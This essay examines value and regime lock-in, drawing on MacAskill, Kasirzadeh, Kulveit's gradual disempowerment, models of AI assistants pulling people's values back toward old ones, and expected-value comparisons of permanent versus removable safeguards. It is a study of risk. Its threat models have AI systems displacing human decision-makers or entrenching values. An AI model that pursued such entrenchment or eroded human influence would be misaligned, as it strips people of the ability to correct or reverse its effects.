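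Children often reject their parents' values, but this too could stop. If most future minds are AIs, somebody will choose their preferences, and people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences as well. Rulers would not need to surveil a population designed to support them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if people built the moral views of their time into everyone who came after them. For those views to last, however, they would have to be copied very exactly, because small errors would add up over many generations.

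People might also alter their own minds. A zealot could choose never to doubt again, or choose to want to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep that desire. The zealot could then never reconsider, and only other people could reverse the change.

Finally, external shocks to regimes might become rarer. New inventions would stop if there were nothing left to discover, though a regime would first have to survive all the earlier ones. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could coexist behind fixed borders, and whoever first claimed a distant star system might keep it. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders, but only until attackers found new weapons.

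A regime would not need all these methods at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". As with extinction risk, they can keep power forever only if their risk of losing it falls fast enough. But because each period is twice as long as the last, a constant 10% chance of losing power in each one still leaves them a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

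In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a reason why several chances to reverse course might disappear within a short time. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people and institutions speed up much less. They calculate that if the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Governments would face many decisions that are hard to reverse, with little time to learn by trial and error.

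### Whether anything could last that long

MacAskill is not confident that these events will happen. He thinks events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a judgement, and it is easy to doubt because no government has lasted nearly as long as the periods he has in mind. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of failure below one in 1.4 million.

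He answers the appeal to history by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that a changeable process can settle down, but friction stops a roulette wheel, and his mechanisms would have to have the same effect in politics.

The purges MacAskill cites as evidence that rulers will try to entrench themselves also show how such attempts fail. Hitler's regime lasted 12 years and Pol Pot's less than four, and foreign armies ended both. Stalin kept power until he died, and his successors began to denounce him within three years. These rulers lost power to foreign rivals or death, two of the threats that MacAskill expects technology to remove. Another of his examples, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, did have a lasting effect. It killed about 200,000 people, and the Christian sect had disappeared from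 Europe by 1350. Judging by these cases, permanently destroying a set of values seems much easier than preserving one.

Removing most of the dangers that could end a regime isn't enough to make it permanent, though, because a single remaining danger can limit how long it lasts. Suppose a regime faces seven separate dangers, each with a 1% chance per century of ending it. It would last about 15 centuries on average. Removing six of the dangers would extend that to 100 centuries, or 10,000 years, which is still very short compared with a million years.

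Competition may be a source of change that is hard to remove. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. They might fight until one destroyed the others, and natural selection would then continue on a longer timescale. Strong defences would prevent this only if they stayed strong. A single world government would prevent it on Earth, but in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* the economist Robin Hanson argues that even this government would meet expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is the wrong word. MacAskill could accept this, since he requires only that an effect last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

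Distance would limit a central authority even without aliens. A settlement 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer, so it would have to enforce the constitution by itself. If its copy went wrong, nobody could correct it quickly. No regime could outlast the last stars, which Tarsney expects to burn out in about 100 trillion years.

The concept of lock-in is still loosely defined. *Here Are The Pathways*, by a researcher who works on preventing lock-in, uses the term for a feature of the world that stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer, and calls this definition "a bit vague". It would cover both a law that lasts 300 years and a regime that lasts a million, although the difference between them is enormous in Tarsney's model. There is good evidence for the shorter kind of lock-in. The case for the longer kind rests on technologies that nobody has built, and it is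 more convincing about whether permanence is possible than about whether it is likely.

### Losing control one step at a time

A lock-in can happen without anyone planning it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The usual "decisive" hypothesis is that a very capable AI causes one sudden disaster. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms such as misinformation, lost privacy and economic disruption gradually make society less resilient, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

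Suppose a society has a 0.1% chance each year of meeting a shock it can't survive. Over 60 years the total risk is about 6%. If the harms from AI doubled the yearly chance every decade, the total would be 47%. The final shock might be an ordinary recession or epidemic that the society would once have survived, so people looking only at that shock would miss the cause. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis must still be supported by a reason to think the collapse would be permanent, because societies have recovered from very severe ones.

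Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence slowly, even without a collapse. According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, they expect this to happen as AI systems overtake human experts in one area after another. AI would first replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated content would change the culture, and governments would function well without much participation by citizens. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and consider it effectively irreversible.

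It is unclear how such a path could be irreversible if people can undo each step. In a Markov chain, if every step can be retraced, the whole path can be retraced one step at a time. The claim that the path is irreversible must therefore depend on something that a list of separate steps leaves out.

Early choices about AI could become permanent if each step is reversible only for a while. Suppose a government hands one department a year to AI systems and can take each one back only within five years, because after that the former staff have retired or forgotten their skills. Each handover is reversible at first, but after 20 years the government has handed over 20 departments and can recover only the last five.

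Small doubts about each step also add up. If each of 50 steps has an independent 98% chance of being reversible, the chance that all of them are is about 36%. Even when reversal is possible, it may not be in anyone's interest to reverse alone. A company that rehires people while its competitors keep using cheaper AI systems may go bankrupt, even if all the companies could have reversed course together. A regulator who asks only whether the next step is reversible would approve every step in each of these cases.

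In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) models the loss of skills as having a threshold. As institutions rely more on AI and rush from one visible crisis to the next, they lose experts. Below a certain level, rebuilding the expertise costs more than they are willing to pay. In the simulation, they reach that level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. The mechanism is plausible, but the dates are weakly supported because they come from one author's simulation of a future nobody has observed.

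AI assistants could also slow changes in people's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants learn what they value and then draw them back towards it. Let w be how quickly people adapt to changing conditions, α how strongly the assistant pulls on them, and λ how quickly it updates its picture of them. If the values that suit the conditions move at a steady speed v, their equations imply that people's own values trail behind by

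(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With w = 0.1 and no assistant, people are 10 steps behind. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 puts them 50 steps behind, while one that updates ten times as fast (λ = 0.5) puts them only 14 behind. The researchers warn that a fixed strength of alignment could cause value lock-in, and they recommend making alignment more adaptive. However, "lock-in" is too strong a word for this steady case, because people's values keep changing even though they are out of date. Values get permanently stuck only if λ is zero, meaning the assistant never updates. If conditions then changed once and stayed changed, an assistant with α = 0.2 would let people's values move only a third of the way from the old ones to those that fit the new conditions.

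Jedlička thinks both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group portray society as too passive. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. People have often organised to resist new technology, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ. Fear of powerful AI could change politics enough to stop people from building it.

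In the two-state model, resistance of this kind is an exit from the bad state. The criticism is partly right, because a forecast that leaves out every such exit will overestimate the chance of permanence. If three large blocs each had an independent 50% chance of gradual disempowerment, the chance that all three would suffer it would be one in eight. But the screenwriters' strike could work because the studios needed screenwriters. People whom AI has already replaced can't put pressure on anyone by refusing to work, so this kind of exit becomes less likely as AI replaces more people. Competition might also push a bloc that had kept people in charge to follow the others. Jedlička warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have done so in the past, and he admits that conflict could permanently set a society's path.

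### Safeguards that are hard to remove

Lock-in can also preserve something good. Tarsney's examples of lasting improvements include constitutional rights and better treatment of beings whose interests people now ignore. MacAskill suggests that an AI-enforced treaty could spare two countries the damage of a war. He adds that if the American founders' liberal ideas ended up in the institutions that govern advanced AI, the founders would have shaped the very distant future much as they hoped.

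Protection against extinction has to last as long as the danger does, so a safeguard is of limited use if the next government can abolish it. Making it impossible to abolish, however, would itself be a lock-in. Hanson notices this tension in MacAskill's earlier proposals. They would create a central power strong enough to stop cultural change for a while so that no single set of values could take over, but the same power could impose a set of values.

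People in almost every past century were confident of moral views that later generations rejected, which is a reason to be wary of locking in today's values. Someone who trusts their own values may still want to lock them in, and MacAskill describes how reckless it can seem to leave values open when a fascist regime might one day take over. However, the fascists would reason in the same way about their own values.

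Whether to make a safeguard permanent or removable depends on how likely it is to be a bad one. Suppose an ordinary century is worth 1 and, without a safeguard, each century carries a 1% risk of extinction. The safeguard lowers this risk to 0.1%. A century under a good safeguard is also worth 1, but a century under a bad one, which turns out to enforce an oppressive order, is worth −10. If the safeguard is removable, people give up a good one with a 1% chance per century and a bad one with a 10% chance, and the world then has no safeguard again. With these invented figures, the expected value of the future is as follows.

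| Chance that the safeguard is bad | No safeguard | Removable safeguard | Permanent safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 173 | 450 |
| 20% | 100 | 145 | −1,200 |
| 60% | 100 | 73 | −5,600 |

The permanent safeguard is best if the chance that it is bad is below about 8%. The removable one is best between 8% and 45%, and above that people do better without either. A good safeguard loses much of its value if it is removable, because people may abandon it by mistake. These results give some support to the "explicitly temporary commitments" that Forethought's *Better Futures* discusses as one way of keeping options open, at least while people are unsure what they want to preserve.

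The removable safeguard is worth having only because people are more likely to remove a bad safeguard than a good one. If they were equally likely to remove either, the removable safeguard would never be the best of the three choices, however likely it was to be bad. A government that designed its citizens to approve of it would take away this advantage. The law might still let them remove the safeguard, but they would be no more likely to do so if it were oppressive.
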